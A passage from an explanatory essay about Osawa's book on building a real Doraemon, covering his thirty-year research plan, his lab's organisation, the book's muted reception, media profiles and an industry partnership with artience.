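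LEC doesn't fit neatly into a contrast between relationships and capability. Reading a hint is a social skill, but the researchers improved it by changing the software, and no human guests or hosts took part in the trial. The result is evidence that Osawa's ideas about people can help engineers build a more capable machine. Whether people would grow fonder of a robot because it took hints better remains untested.

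### Thirty years, from 2014 to 2044

Osawa made his plan in 2014, in his fourth year at university, and gave himself until 2044. By 2023, he told Ad Studies, he had finished the first quarter and was in the second. The work he counted as done was his doctorate, the research centre, the young researchers' community, a definition of Doraemon and a prototype robot built to fit that definition. He felt he had outlined how to make Doraemon.

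For 2029, the halfway point, Osawa wanted results from his recently started Community AI Project and better conditions for concentrating on Doraemon. He also hoped to match what he had achieved in the first quarter. These are mostly organisational goals rather than milestones such as a robot that a family still talks to after six months, so an outsider will find it hard to tell in 2029 whether Doraemon is on schedule. He told Keio University in 2026 that the past ten years had gone faster than expected.

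Osawa's concern with organisation is partly practical. In his first year of running a laboratory he worked closely with every student, but when he tried to do the same with a larger group in the second year, he ended up in hospital twice in one month. A thirty-year project that depends so heavily on one person is fragile. Until 2022 his laboratory had one team working on robots in which people sense a mind, one on programs that read people's minds, and one on putting the technology to use and supporting the organisation. In 2023 three experienced researchers joined him, and each took charge of a team. He wanted to start combining the work on robots with the work on mind-reading, but no team was assigned to get a robot to sense a mind in itself.

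The 2044 deadline is also less strict than it sounds. Osawa told Keio University that the project will be complete that year, but without settling on one perfect Doraemon. He wants the experts and members of the public who take part to find happiness in building Doraemon together, and he runs a group where children work on their own.

This fits Osawa's definition of Doraemon by social recognition, but it would also let him declare the project complete in 2044 with almost any robot, even one that few people accept as Doraemon. To set a real test while allowing for people's different images of Doraemon, he could let several groups build their own versions and check a year later whether the people who live with each one accept it as Doraemon.

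## How Japanese readers and media received the book

Searches under the Japanese title found no sustained review of *Seriously Building Doraemon* by a newspaper, a specialist or an ordinary reader, though some may well exist. The closest thing to a review is a short notice that Ad Studies printed at the end of its 2023 interview with Osawa, more than three years after the book came out.

The notice is two sentences long. The editors praise the book's plain language and single out Osawa's distinctive view of how people and AI relate, which they find full of ideas for thinking about a happy society with AI. They don't explain that view or raise any doubts about it. The notice is closer to a recommendation than an independent verdict, since editors who had just given Osawa six pages were unlikely to attack his book.

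Osawa's interview in Ad Studies, a magazine about advertising research, was the first in a feature on making use of AI. The editors introduced it by saying that high performance is not enough and that people also want AI to have a charm that wins their hearts. They gave Osawa room to explain social recognition, his three steps and Dennett's stances. The interviewer asked him to clarify several points but never asked whether a robot might win acceptance without having a mind. When the interviewer suggested that everyone, including people who find science difficult, would accept technology developed in Osawa's way, Osawa replied more cautiously that many people are uncomfortable with technology and that someone they like can make it easier for them to accept.

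Library holdings are a modest sign of the book's reach. CiNii lists 100 libraries with copies, mostly at universities, though the figure is undated. The National Diet Library's search service also lists copies in at least five public library systems: the prefectural libraries of Toyama, Ishikawa, Fukui and Aichi, and the city libraries of Nagoya. Libraries may have acquired the book partly because it belongs to an established series. Library catalogues don't record how many people borrowed it or whether they found it convincing.

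### Publicity for Osawa and his dream

Osawa has attracted far more attention than his book. In 2022 Forbes Japan included him in its 30 Under 30, a list of thirty young people from Japan who it thinks will change the world. The listing recognized him rather than the book, and he had been winning prizes long before he published it. In 2014, for example, he became the youngest person to receive a young researcher award from a Japanese chapter of the IEEE, the international engineering association.

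tourism.jp's 2025 interview has little to do with the book's argument. It belongs to a series in which people from outside the travel business discuss what travel will be like in five years. The introduction mentions HAI, but the conversation is mainly about Osawa's dream, teamwork and travel. He recommends going away on the last weekend of every month, with the trips planned a year ahead, to make time for new ideas. He comes closest to his research when he distinguishes being unsurprised by a new technology from being ready to accept it. People might not be surprised that they could travel by remote-controlled robot, he says, but that doesn't mean they would want to.

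Keio University's 2026 profile of Osawa is also mostly a life story. It opens with why he chose Doraemon and ends with his advice to students whose dreams others have dismissed. In between, he explains why he thinks conventional deep learning is not enough to give a robot a heart, and why he looks to the relationship between Nobita and Doraemon instead. The Japanese version appeared in the university's magazine, 塾, in a column about graduates, where a hostile interview would be unlikely. Both Keio and tourism.jp mention the book only in their biographical notes.

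Osawa's ideas have also attracted a business partner, the chemicals company artience, formerly Toyo Ink. The company and Osawa's laboratory announced joint research on what it might be like to live with AI agents in artience's 2024 press release, *Osawa Laboratory, Nihon University, College of Humanities and Sciences*. artience plans to use its sensors, and its software for analysing the data they collect, in the project.

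This announcement has more to do with Osawa's argument than the travel interview does. Satoru Takashima, artience's president, said he fully sympathised with the idea that a personal agent close to each individual could make the world happier. He wants AI to be more than a tool. A researcher from the laboratory added that people would also have to tolerate such agents. Osawa said he wanted to turn HAI into an industry and needed like-minded partners outside universities to do it. These are statements of shared hopes, and nobody in the press release examines whether social recognition is a good definition of a mind. The release's selected list of the laboratory's research includes Osawa's doctoral thesis and two papers, but not the 2020 book.

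The book's title, or a close variant, appears in several other places. The headline of the press release describes the laboratory as one that "Creates Doraemon in earnest". 塾 used the exact Japanese title in a headline, and Osawa runs a children's group whose name includes it. He may have been using the phrase before 2020, so its popularity is not necessarily due to the book.

Journalists like Osawa's phrase about creating a real Doraemon, which fits into the first line of a profile more easily than a theory of social recognition. He told tourism.jp that he could introduce himself simply by saying that this was his dream. New students in his laboratory start with intensive training in how to introduce themselves, and he has written a second book for PHP on the subject, *Jibun no Hanashi wo Shiyou* ("Let's Talk About Ourselves").

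### From laughter to acceptance

Osawa told Keio that some adults laughed at his childhood plan and others wished him luck, but even then he could tell they didn't mean it. His father once doubted him over a much smaller project. When Osawa was in his fifth year at primary school, they went to Akihabara, Tokyo's electronics district, and his father told him he could never build something as difficult as what he had just bought. Osawa shut himself in his room and finished it. He told Ad Studies how pleased he was by his father's astonishment.

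Osawa told tourism.jp that by 2025 people no longer reacted with doubt when he said he wanted to build Doraemon. He attributes the change largely to his research. At first he had no results to show, and he hid that weakness behind an urge to beat the people who doubted him. Later he could persuade people with arguments and show them what he could build.

This is plausible, but other things changed too. Adults are quicker to laugh at a small boy than at a professor with a research centre, and ChatGPT has made talking to a machine an everyday experience. Osawa also now spends time with interviewers and research partners who came to him out of interest in his project. His testimony is good evidence of how people's reactions to him have changed, but weaker evidence of what the Japanese public thinks.

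The book probably didn't start the change, because Osawa had already been speaking openly about his dream for about six years when it came out. It may have won him more supporters, but he doesn't credit it in his interviews with tourism.jp and Keio.

Readers may also be delighted that a serious researcher wants to build Doraemon and still think that a robot cannot acquire a mind by general agreement. It is unclear from friendly profiles which readers feel this way. artience has gone beyond encouragement by agreeing to do research with Osawa, but its announcement doesn't include a budget, a timetable or a planned product.
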